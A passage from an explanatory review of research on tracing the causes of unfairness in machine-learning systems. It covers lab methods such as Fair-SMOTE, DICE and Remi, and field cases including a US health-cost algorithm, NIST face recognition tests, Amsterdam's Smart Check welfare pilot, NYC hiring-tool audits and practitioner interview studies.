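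Accuracy fell in every case. A program that predicted a low income for everyone would be about 76% accurate, at least as accurate as the three models that nearly closed the gaps, and it would have no gap. Chakraborty and colleagues emphasise other measures of performance, on which Fair-SMOTE does much better than such a program. Fair-SMOTE identifies 71% of high earners, compared with 42% for the original model.

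### Removing a step from the program

Before training a model, developers usually prepare the data by filling in missing values, converting categories to numbers or selecting the most useful inputs. In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) tested whether these steps contribute to unfairness. They examined 69 steps in 37 programs, using five datasets. For each step, they trained the program with and without the step, then compared the two sets of predictions for the same people. If a program couldn't run without a step, such as converting categories to numbers, they used a standard alternative for the comparison. They repeated each comparison ten times.

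For demographic parity, the calculation gives each person a score of +1 if the step changes the prediction to favourable, −1 if the step changes it to unfavourable and 0 if the prediction stays the same. The step's effect is the difference between the two groups' average scores. Like a pair test, this calculation doesn't require correct answers, but the researchers also used measures based on error rates, which do require them.

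The results can be hard to interpret. One program for the German Credit data used two preparation steps, and its approval rates for women and men differed by 0.5 points. Without either step, the rates differed by 11.7 points in favour of men. Biswas and Rajan traced the improvement to a step that selects high-scoring inputs, which turned favourable predictions into unfavourable ones for 3.6% of men and 1.1% of women. By their measure, this step is biased in favour of women, but it offsets a bias in favour of men elsewhere in the program, so removing it would make the program less fair.

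In the Titanic passenger data, 20.2% of records had a missing value. Deleting those records introduced bias, while filling the gaps with averages or common values did much less harm. Biswas and Rajan cite evidence that minority groups' records often have more missing values, so deletion can leave those groups with too few cases. One program extracted titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the passengers' names to help predict who survived, which created a large gap between men and women.

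The result also depended on the fairness measure. In one program for the Adult data, two preparation steps favoured one sex by three of the measures and the other sex by the fourth. Some steps had different effects with another type of model. An experiment can therefore show that a step widened a particular gap in a particular program, but not that the step is a source of unfairness in general. Biswas and Rajan note that their measures capture differences in predictions and that the root cause may be the training data or the algorithm.

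### Switching neurons on and off

In *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of bias inside the trained model. Their tool, DICE, first measures how much information about protected attributes a network uses. Suppose sex, race and age group give 16 possible combinations. DICE runs a person's record through the network with each combination and groups outputs that are nearly the same. If all 16 outputs match, the network has used no protected information about that person. If they fall into four groups of four, it has used 2 bits, and if all 16 differ, it has used 4 bits, the maximum.

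After searching for people with high scores, DICE forces one neuron at a time to be active and then inactive, as long as the network's accuracy stays within an acceptable range. It measures the neuron's effect as the difference between the two scores. In a six-layer network trained on the Adult data, the second layer was the most sensitive. Switching off its 15th neuron reduced the score by 19.6%, and switching on its 19th reduced it by 17.6%. A repair based on these neurons reduced discrimination by 20% and accuracy by 3%.

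Monjezi and colleagues hoped that locating bias within a network would also show where it came from. They take a cause in the input layer as a sign that the training data were discriminatory, and they say that the internal layers and neurons DICE identifies were inadequately trained.

This inference does not hold, because training uses the data to set the weights in every layer. A network trained on the labels of doctors who overlooked a disease in group B might store that pattern deep in its internal layers, even though the training worked perfectly and the labels were at fault. A network at another hospital, trained on correct labels with a method that neglects rare cases, might end up with exactly the same weights. DICE would then point to the same neurons in both networks, so finding those neurons does not show whether the data or the algorithm caused the bias.

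Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026), in *FairLint-DL*, built a similar analysis into a code editor. A developer selects a dataset, and the tool trains its own small network on it, with about 4,000 parameters, and looks for bias in that network. On the Adult data, it identified the second layer as the most sensitive, and neurons 30, 17 and 8 in that layer as having the most impact. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari note that DICE had also identified the second layer.

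The agreement is weak evidence about the data, since FairLint-DL follows the network design used in the earlier work. The neurons' numbers can't be compared, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes their numbers but leaves every output the same. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari also acknowledge that the bias they detect is in the tool's network and may differ from the bias in the model a company uses.

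The tool's main score may also measure something other than discrimination. It averages the model's predicted probabilities over all versions of a person, then calculates the uncertainty of that average in bits. According to the published formula, a model that gave someone a 30% chance of bad credit regardless of age or sex would score 0.88 bits. The tool counts any score above 0.1 bits as discriminatory, which by this formula includes every average probability between about 1.3% and 98.7%.

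This could explain why FairLint-DL marked all 200 people it tested from the German Credit data as victims of discrimination, even though their age and sex hardly affected the predictions. When the tool varied those attributes, the lowest predicted probability was on average 94% of the highest. The tool also ranks neurons by their effect on the same score, so some of the neurons it identifies as sources of bias may control the network's confidence and have little to do with bias.

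### Tests in which the researchers knew the cause

The best check on these methods is to plant a known cause of bias and see whether they find it. Pradhan and colleagues did this on a small scale by adding poisoned records to their training data. A standard tool for detecting unusual records found none of them, because they resembled the genuine ones. When the researchers grouped the data into clusters and ranked them by estimated influence, the top two clusters contained almost 70% of the poisoned records. They call this result promising and leave a detailed study for later.

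Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, used six short decision programs whose logic they could read. Their tool, Remi, turns the results of pair tests into rules:

1. Pair each person with a counterpart who differs in the protected attribute and anything that depends on it, and label the pair unfair if the program's decisions differ.
2. Train a decision tree to tell the fair pairs from the unfair ones.
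3. Read off the conditions along each branch that leads to "unfair" as a rule.

One of the programs decides whom to hire from two inputs, the rank of an applicant's college (lower is better) and years of experience. It hires anyone whose college is ranked 5th or better, and anyone else whose years of experience are greater than the college's rank minus 5. Ethnicity isn't an input, but in the simulated population, applicants with an ethnicity score above 10 have 5 added to their college's rank. An applicant with 13 years of experience and a college ranked 16th is hired, because 13 is greater than 11. With the 5 added, the rank would be 21, and the program would reject the applicant for not having more than 16 years of experience.

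Among 30,000 simulated applicants, 2,250 received a different decision from their counterpart. Remi's rules covered about 2,234 of them. The rule that covered the most cases applied to 301 applicants. It described applicants with college ranks of about 15 to 17 and 12 to 15 years of experience whose counterparts had a higher ethnicity score and a worse college rank. This rule comes close to the known cause, since it includes the path from ethnicity to college to hiring.

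A developer would still have to work back from Remi's nearly 100 rules to the real cause, a single line of code that adds 5. Apart from the top-ranked colleges, the unfair decisions all fall in a diagonal band where experience lies between the college's rank minus 5 and the rank itself. A decision tree can only divide applicants by one input at a time, so it needs many small boxes to cover the band. When Akash and colleagues used the rules to send doubtful cases to a human, the number of unfair decisions fell from 2,250 to 2, but the rules also stopped 2,670 fair ones.

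The researchers also knew from the code that college rank was linked to ethnicity, so they adjusted the rank whenever they changed ethnicity. A tester usually would not know this, and changing ethnicity alone would have revealed no unfair decisions, as with race in Amazon's delivery software.

Results varied widely across the other programs. For one that assesses the risk of reoffending, a rule with two conditions (aged 20 or under, with three or fewer prior offences) covered all 206 unfair decisions and matched the program's logic. For another, which involves chance, the rules covered only about 53% of the unfair decisions.

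### From small programs to large models

Akash and colleagues also applied Remi to neural networks trained on the Adult data, the largest of which had 221 neurons. For twelve of these networks, the rules covered between 41% and 84% of the unfair pairs that another tool had found. Each network needed more than 430 rules, averaging 14 to 19 conditions per rule, although the data have only 13 attributes. Rules that long are hard for a person to use as an explanation. Nobody knew the true cause of the discrimination in these networks, so the coverage figures measure only how well the rules describe where it occurs.

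Gopher's estimates became unreliable at an even smaller scale. Its influence functions greatly underestimated the effect of removing records from the Adult data, using a neural network with one layer of 10 neurons. The calculation also becomes harder as models grow. The matrix H has one row and one column for every parameter, so a network with 4,000 parameters has 16 million entries, and a model with a billion parameters would have a billion billion. Developers can approximate the matrix, but that adds more error. Checking an estimate by retraining takes seconds for a small model and could take months for a large language model.

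Gopher and Remi also rely on columns in the data, such as age, marital status or years of experience, to describe their findings. The text that a language model learns from has no such columns, so someone would have to decide which of its features to record before either tool could search them. The steering experiments on language models avoid this problem by changing a concept inside the model, but like DICE, they identify where a model represents something, not how it came to do so.

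Localisation has so far succeeded on programs short enough for a person to read, where developers need help least. It may still work on large models despite these obstacles.

### Why a successful remedy does not identify the source

Most of these methods have been tried on the Adult data, and each produced a different kind of answer:

| Method | What the researchers changed | What they found for the Adult data |
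|---|---|---|
| Gopher | Training records | Removing all married people eliminated nearly all of the gap |
| Fair-SMOTE | Balance of the data, suspect records | The gap in true positive rates fell from 24 points to 2 |
| Fairway | Settings of the algorithm | The same gap fell from 24 points to 3 |
| Biswas and Rajan | Preparation steps | Merging education levels and grouping ages caused unfairness in one program |
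| DICE | Neurons | Switching off one neuron in the second layer cut the use of protected information by 19.6% |

These findings don't contradict each other, because the models and fairness measures differed. But in every case, the researchers traced the bias to the kind of thing they had chosen to change. If a change reduces a gap, the gap depends on the thing changed, under the conditions of that experiment. That thing may not be at fault, though, because changing it can also compensate for a fault elsewhere, as the selection step did in the German Credit program.

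Even when the cause of a bias is fully known, there may be several ways to remedy it. In the hiring program, an employer could eliminate the 2,250 unfair decisions by correcting the college ranks, ignoring them or hiring everyone. Only correcting the ranks reverses what the planted line of code did. Ignoring them might be the better policy if they reflected unequal access to good colleges rather than a mistake. Hiring everyone would satisfy a fairness test but be useless to the employer.

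Useless remedies like these are a particular problem for fairness. Developers can also misidentify the cause of low accuracy, but deleting all the data or giving everyone the same answer won't raise accuracy, whereas either change can close a fairness gap. An experimenter trying to locate the source of a gap therefore has to check what else the remedy changed, including how many correct decisions were lost.

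A more demanding experiment would plant different causes of bias and test whether a method can tell them apart. Researchers could train one network on records with biased labels and another on correct records with a training method that neglects rare cases, adjusting both until they had the same gap. A method that can locate the source should trace the gap to the labels in the first network and to the training method in the second. Gopher can only identify records and DICE can only identify parts of the network, so neither could pass this test on its own.

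## Observations of AI systems in use

Most of the experiments on locating bias used small models and public records of cases that closed long ago. Investigators have also examined systems that hospitals, governments and employers were using or about to use. In the four cases below, investigators' access to data varied widely, and this largely determined whether they could measure a gap between groups, see why earlier tests had missed it and identify its cause.

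### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the largest, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital.

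The researchers had each patient's risk score, the insurance claims the algorithm used as inputs, and the outcome it was built to predict. They also had patients' later diagnoses, test results and costs. They based their analysis on these records and did not need to understand the model's internal workings.

The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. In the simulation, the proportion of Black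 patients among those put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm didn't use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed, and by that standard it was nearly even between Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 that year and white patients had costs of $4,995. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs. A fairness test based on costs would also have missed the problem.

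Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. An accurate prediction of costs therefore understated how ill Black patients were, a case of label bias. To check this explanation, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, changing only the outcome to be predicted. These are the results for the patients each model placed in the top 3%:

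| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The first model would score best on an accuracy test based on costs, and the third on one based on illness. The choice of label therefore affected measured accuracy too, but it changed the racial make-up of the group more, nearly doubling the Black share.

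This is stronger evidence of a cause than the localisation experiments on the Adult data provided, because the researchers also measured the mechanism directly by comparing the costs of equally ill patients. The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with one that combined cost and health reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

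Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine from the data why equally ill Black patients cost less, but they suggest barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Poor access to care can also leave illnesses undiagnosed, so counting diagnoses may have understated the gap. Design choices other than the label may also matter. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case to examine how the choice of inputs affects which patients a programme selects.

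### Face analysis on a small test set and a very large one

When Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that classify faces by sex, they could only send photographs and read the answers. Dark-skinned women made up as little as 4.4% of the photographs in the standard benchmarks. At that share, even the highest error rate they found for that group, 34.7%, would add only 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

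*Gender Shades* (2018) introduced a test set of 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The set included enough people of each sex and skin type to show that gender classification programs made more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, for whom no program's error rate exceeded 0.8%. The test didn't identify the cause, so other researchers could later argue about the role of makeup and training photographs.

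The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs much larger tests of a different task, face recognition, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. Because the task is different, NIST's figures can't show whether the programs in *Gender Shades* have improved. In face recognition, a false positive links two different people, and a false negative fails to link two photographs of one person.

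For its 2019 study, NIST had mugshots with race recorded, but its other photographs recorded only the person's country of birth. For these it used 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where country of birth is a reasonable proxy for race. In one test, NIST searched an FBI collection of 1.6 million mugshots and found more false positives for African American women. It reported that some algorithms did not have such high rates, and that the most equitable were also among the most accurate. A buyer who chose by accuracy for this task would therefore have had a good chance of getting one of the fairer products.

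The false positive table in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, lists each algorithm's highest and lowest rates among 50 groups and the ratio between them. The groups combine five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. NIST compares people of the same sex, age band and region, and sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall rate is 3 in 100,000 comparisons. Measuring errors this rare requires an enormous test set. The 1,270 photographs in *Gender Shades* were enough to find a gap of more than 30 percentage points in error rates, but they would make only about 806,000 pairs. At NIST's overall rate, about 24 of those pairs would be false matches, which is too few to compare 50 groups.

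People disagree about how much the remaining differences matter. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the US technology think tank ITIF, points out that five of the 17 most accurate algorithms in the 2019 data had false negative rates below 1% in every group. One of the best algorithms exceeded 1% for only two groups, Somali and Liberian women under 45, and stayed below 1.4% for both.

These figures are fairly reassuring for border checks, because a traveller whom a passport gate fails to recognise can usually show the passport to an officer. They are less reassuring for police searches, where a false positive can lead to a false accusation. If a program compares a suspect's photograph with 100,000 others, a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 produces about three false matches. If the rate is ten times higher for the suspect's group and the collection consists of similar people, the search produces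 about 30.

The newest products appear to be improving. *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, from Biometric Update, reports that average errors and differences between groups were both falling among the newest entries in NIST's tests of programs that estimate age. Slides by NIST's Grother show one company's face recognition errors falling between 2017 and 2026. A police force that hasn't updated its software doesn't benefit from such improvements, and the slides list the use of old algorithms as a risk.

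According to NIST, false negatives depend strongly on image quality, so a gap between groups can come from poor lighting of dark-skinned people or from a camera that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people. False positives vary between groups even when the photographs are good, possibly because the training images included too few people from some groups. NIST does not say which cause explains a particular algorithm's results. The distinction is still useful to an airport, which could try better lighting to reduce false negatives but would probably need a different algorithm to reduce false positives.

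### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of faulty applications, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports says its journalists received the code, documents and several versions of the model from the city. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists instead wrote tests that city officials ran on the real data, returning only totals for each group. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city couldn't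 exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

Amsterdam's Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model designed to show people how each input affects the score. It used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

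The city decided that Smart Check would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of each group. The choice mattered, as these results for the original model show:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
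| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last. The city's measure was also easier to apply, because investigators have to establish the truth only about people the model flags.

Before the pilot, the city ran the original model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap by citizenship, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

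The city then reweighted the training cases. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. It did the reverse among applications that had not needed investigation. The gap by nationality nearly disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city then piloted the model in 2023 on nearly 1,600 live applications.

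| | Group wrongly flagged more often, by citizenship | Group wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, before the pilot | Non-Dutch (by 30%) | Men (by 14%) |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, during the pilot | Dutch | Women (by 22%) |

The earlier tests had therefore failed to predict both the direction of the bias and the model's accuracy. The model flagged more people than the city intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The journalists also found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, a gap the city had not looked for. Reweighting the data by nationality had widened this gap.

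Lighthouse Reports could explain why the model flagged too many applicants. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population, so the model's threshold for flagging someone was probably too low, and raising it could have fixed the problem. But neither the city nor the journalists established why the bias had changed direction, even though they could inspect the model and knew exactly how the city had altered the training data. The applicants might have changed, the reweighting might have worked differently on new cases, or staff might have judged flagged applications differently once the model was live.

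Chance could also explain the difference. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 16.5% of women and 13.5% of men, a relative difference of 22%. The 95% confidence interval for the 3-point gap would run from about −0.5 to 6.5 points, which includes zero. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many people in each group, the interval would exclude zero.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. Some of the team had wanted another 12 months to test and improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project,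 plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

The city's own pages are more favourable. openresearch.amsterdam describes the pilot's results as positive on the chosen measures and attributes the end of the project to the council's concerns. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the pre-pilot finding that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did. The register does not mention that the pilot produced different results.

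Stopping the pilot did not remove bias from the welfare system. As the Pulitzer Center article points out, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, allows employers to use an automated tool in hiring or promotion only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

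The audit has to report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing it.

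The scoring rule can hide a gap in who gets selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates and 15 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.33.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. All of these low ratios involved race or a combination of race and sex.

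The figures depend heavily on applicants whose sex or race nobody recorded. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios, and 83% of the audits had some. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far they could change a group's selection rate:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Here "selected" and "applied" count the known members of the group, and x is the number of people with missing information. Suppose 50 more people of unrecorded sex had applied in the example with 100 men and 100 women. If all 50 were women and the tool had rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 40/150, or 27%, and the impact ratio would be 0.53. If the tool had selected all 50 women, the rate would be 60% and the ratio 1.2. The published ratio of 0.8 is therefore compatible with either a large disadvantage or a moderate advantage for women.

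With bounds calculated this way, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits provided hardly any evidence about real hiring. The law lets auditors use "test data" if there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which would make the groups look similar whatever the tool did. Auditors can also pool several employers' data, so a company might publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

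Even a good audit under this law could not identify the cause of a gap in selection rates. Auditors report how many people in each group applied and how many the tool selected, but not which candidates were suitable. The gap might come from a biased tool, a difference in qualifications, or an advertisement that attracted different kinds of applicants from each group.

Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues found them for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. The others may not have broken the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether their software falls under it. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or exempt from it, a situation Lucas Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

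An audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city department that enforces the law had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's office said the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post a bias audit, according to a statement reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The department has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, a firm that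 conducts the bias audits the law requires.

A Dutch case suggests a way around the missing group data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a rule-based system that gave risk scores to more than 350,000 students to help decide whose college grants to check. The national statistics office supplied totals by country of birth and origin, so the agency that used the system did not need to ask students about their origins. The auditors also grouped students by other characteristics, without using demographic data. The group with the highest measured bias contained more vocational students and more people who lived close to their parents. This helped the auditors decide where to look, but they think the method should supplement tests with real group data, not replace them.

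### What field evidence adds, and what experiments add

Studying a system in use can show what people do with its predictions. At the hospital, the algorithm also alerted doctors to patients above the 55th percentile, and the doctors could enrol those they thought would benefit. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each score band, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses in each band would have raised it to 26.9%. The doctors therefore did little to correct the algorithm, and a test of its predictions alone could not have shown this.

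Field evidence also lets researchers compare an algorithm with the system it would replace. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too, in a different direction from the original model. Only field evidence can show whether organisations carry out the tests the law requires.

Investigators usually can't rerun events with one thing changed. Amsterdam ran a single pilot, which introduced a new model, new applicants and real consequences at the same time. The city could have scored the same applications with the original model to see how much of the reversal came from the reweighting. It would still have lacked outcomes for applicants that only the original model flagged, unless staff investigated them too. In a laboratory, researchers can repeat a comparison many times with the same people and known outcomes, as Ganesh and colleagues did when they trained one network 50 times.

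The health-care study is the most informative of the four cases because it combined the two kinds of evidence. Real records revealed the gap and the difference in spending, and an experiment on the same records showed what changing the label would do. Few outsiders get the access this required. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment system using five years of real decisions, notes that there is still little evidence about how deployed public-sector systems behave within their organisations.

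### How investigators come to study a system

Well-known cases are a poor guide to how common unfairness is, because most became known when someone found a problem. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) acknowledges that earlier reporting on welfare algorithms had covered "worst-case deployments". If a hospital checks its algorithm and finds no gap between groups, journalists are unlikely to cover the result and researchers may never publish it.

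Selection bias affects the four cases to different degrees. Lighthouse Reports requested Amsterdam's records while the model was still in development, before anyone knew how the pilot would turn out. NIST tests both good and bad algorithms, but only those that developers choose to submit. Gerchick and colleagues collected every hiring audit they could find, but employers with poor results may have been less willing to publish them. That would make hiring tools look fairer than they are. The attention given to scandals has the opposite effect on how fair AI systems in general appear.

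Some agencies use AI systems without testing them for fairness. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

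## Interviews and surveys of people who test AI systems

An outside investigator can find out that a city never tested its welfare model for bias, but often cannot find out why. The test may have been too difficult, or nobody may have asked for one. Researchers have interviewed people who build and test AI systems to look for the reasons.

### Product teams in the first industry study

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies. The teams' products included chatbots, search engines, translation and automatic essay scoring. The researchers then surveyed 267 people in the industry to see how common the interviewees' problems were.

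Most interviewees thought data collection was the most important place to intervene, while academic research at the time mostly treated the training data as fixed and adjusted the algorithm. Among the 21% of survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data, the most common remedy. But the right data could be hard to find. An engineer working on essay scoring needed examples of African American students with high scores, which were rare in the team's data. The engineer didn't know how to find more without paying people to score a large number of essays first.

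Teams also worried about blind spots, meaning groups or harms nobody had thought to check. One interviewee suggested that for a program that assesses writing, the important division might be between native and non-native speakers. Another interviewee's image-captioning product misidentified celebrities from some countries, and the team couldn't easily add photographs of Taiwanese celebrities because nobody on it knew what they looked like. About half of the survey respondents said their teams often discovered serious fairness problems only after release. A team can measure overall accuracy without deciding in advance which groups matter.

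Even when a team knew which groups to compare, it often had no data on who belonged to each one. US school rules typically prevented companies from collecting pupils' demographic details. A company might have figures for a whole school, but only the gifted pupils there might use its product. A team working on automated hiring built a tool to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but found it unreliable and decided not to use it.

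Interviewees often couldn't isolate the cause of a fairness problem, especially in models they considered black boxes, and some had spent a lot of time on fixes that failed. One image-captioning team usually started by collecting more data, while a developer on another called this a last resort because of the cost. Teams mostly relied on intuition to estimate how much data they needed, and testing a guess could take two weeks.

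Teams didn't always fix a fairness problem by addressing its cause. One captioning team found that its system often labelled female doctors as nurses, and traced the problem to unbalanced training data. The team replaced both labels with "healthcare professional", which stopped the offensive captions but made the correct ones less informative.

Few teams had much support for fairness testing. In the survey, 36% of respondents said their team did not prioritise fairness at all, and 21% said their team prioritised it a lot or a great deal. One interviewee said that developers had a checklist for accuracy but nothing similar for fairness. These findings show that companies had put more work into accuracy tests, not that fairness tests are inherently harder.

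Holstein and colleagues deliberately approached teams whose products had been in the news for bias, so their interviewees were probably more motivated than most. The obstacles they describe therefore arise when people try to make a product fairer, which many other teams may not have done.

### One software company in 2024

For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, researchers interviewed 22 people at a South American software company with 1,200 employees. The participants worked on four projects: translating sign language into Portuguese, modelling equipment and processes in the energy sector, using language models in education, and recognising faces. The researchers began with software testers but soon found that data scientists and programmers did most of the fairness testing.

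Participants tested whether a system worked for different kinds of people, such as those with different skin tones or reduced mobility. They also tested whether its answers stayed consistent on unfamiliar inputs and whether the training data were balanced. Only the first kind of test directly compares how a system treats different groups. Using census data, Chakraborty and colleagues found that balanced data don't guarantee a small fairness gap.

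Most of the methods were ad hoc. Teams repeatedly adjusted models in response to feedback, altered details such as people's shirts and hands in photographs, and generated artificial examples of people missing from the data. They rarely used the testing tools that academics have developed. Some of what participants described as testing was an attempt to fix the model, such as adding artificial examples to the training data. This may improve the model, but it doesn't measure whether a gap between groups remains.

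Some participants cited overall performance as evidence of fairness. One said the team used accuracy, recall (the true positive rate) and precision to make sure there were no apparent biases. These measures can reveal a gap between groups only if the team calculates them separately for each group. Another participant warned that accuracy can hide poor performance when the data are unbalanced.

Four participants said they had not fully tested how their models would respond to large changes in data or surroundings. One gave large variations in lighting as an example. Poor lighting can affect fairness as well as accuracy, as with face recognition.

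The researchers identified five obstacles:

- **Poor or unrepresentative data.** Teams had too few examples of some groups to test how well a model worked for them.
- **Lack of time.** Pressure for quick results kept some teams from investigating possible bias in depth.
- **Missing tools and metrics.** Participants lacked specialised tools, and one said that unsuitable metrics had made a model seem better than it was.
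- **Gaps in knowledge.** Many people had never tested AI before, and some thought their teams were not diverse enough to notice certain biases.
- **Black-box behaviour.** Models gave unexpected answers that testers could not explain.

The evidence for the last obstacle, opacity, is mostly about language models that made things up. Making things up makes a system hard to test for any property, so this is weak evidence that opacity affects fairness tests more than accuracy tests.

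### Whether other studies agree

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos interviewed 26 people about projects in 23 countries. Their invitations did not mention fairness, which should have made the sample less skewed towards people who already cared about it. Three participants used explicit fairness measures, 11 relied on general measures such as accuracy, and 12 did little or no evaluation. A table in the paper gives these counts as 2, 16 and 8, but explicit fairness measures were rare by either count. One participant initially said a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%.

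Only one of the 26 named lack of time as a challenge in applying fairness, which seems to contradict the findings from the South American company. However, people who never attempt a fairness test are unlikely to report a lack of time for it, and 16 of the 26 left fairness out of decisions that involved deadlines, performance or usability. One called it the last priority after the deadline.

Some participants worked on subjects such as wireless communication and remote sensing, where a model may not make decisions about people. One described a model that had to predict traffic equally well on all types of road. The low use of fairness measures in this sample therefore doesn't show how many teams neglect a fairness test that their product needs.

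*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people in the industry, gives a more favourable picture. In the early studies, many participants had never tested for fairness, and those who had were often responding to a public incident. In studies published after 2023, many described established company procedures. Some fairness specialists had built dedicated testing pipelines, and some developers tested habitually, especially when their employers helped them learn the tools.

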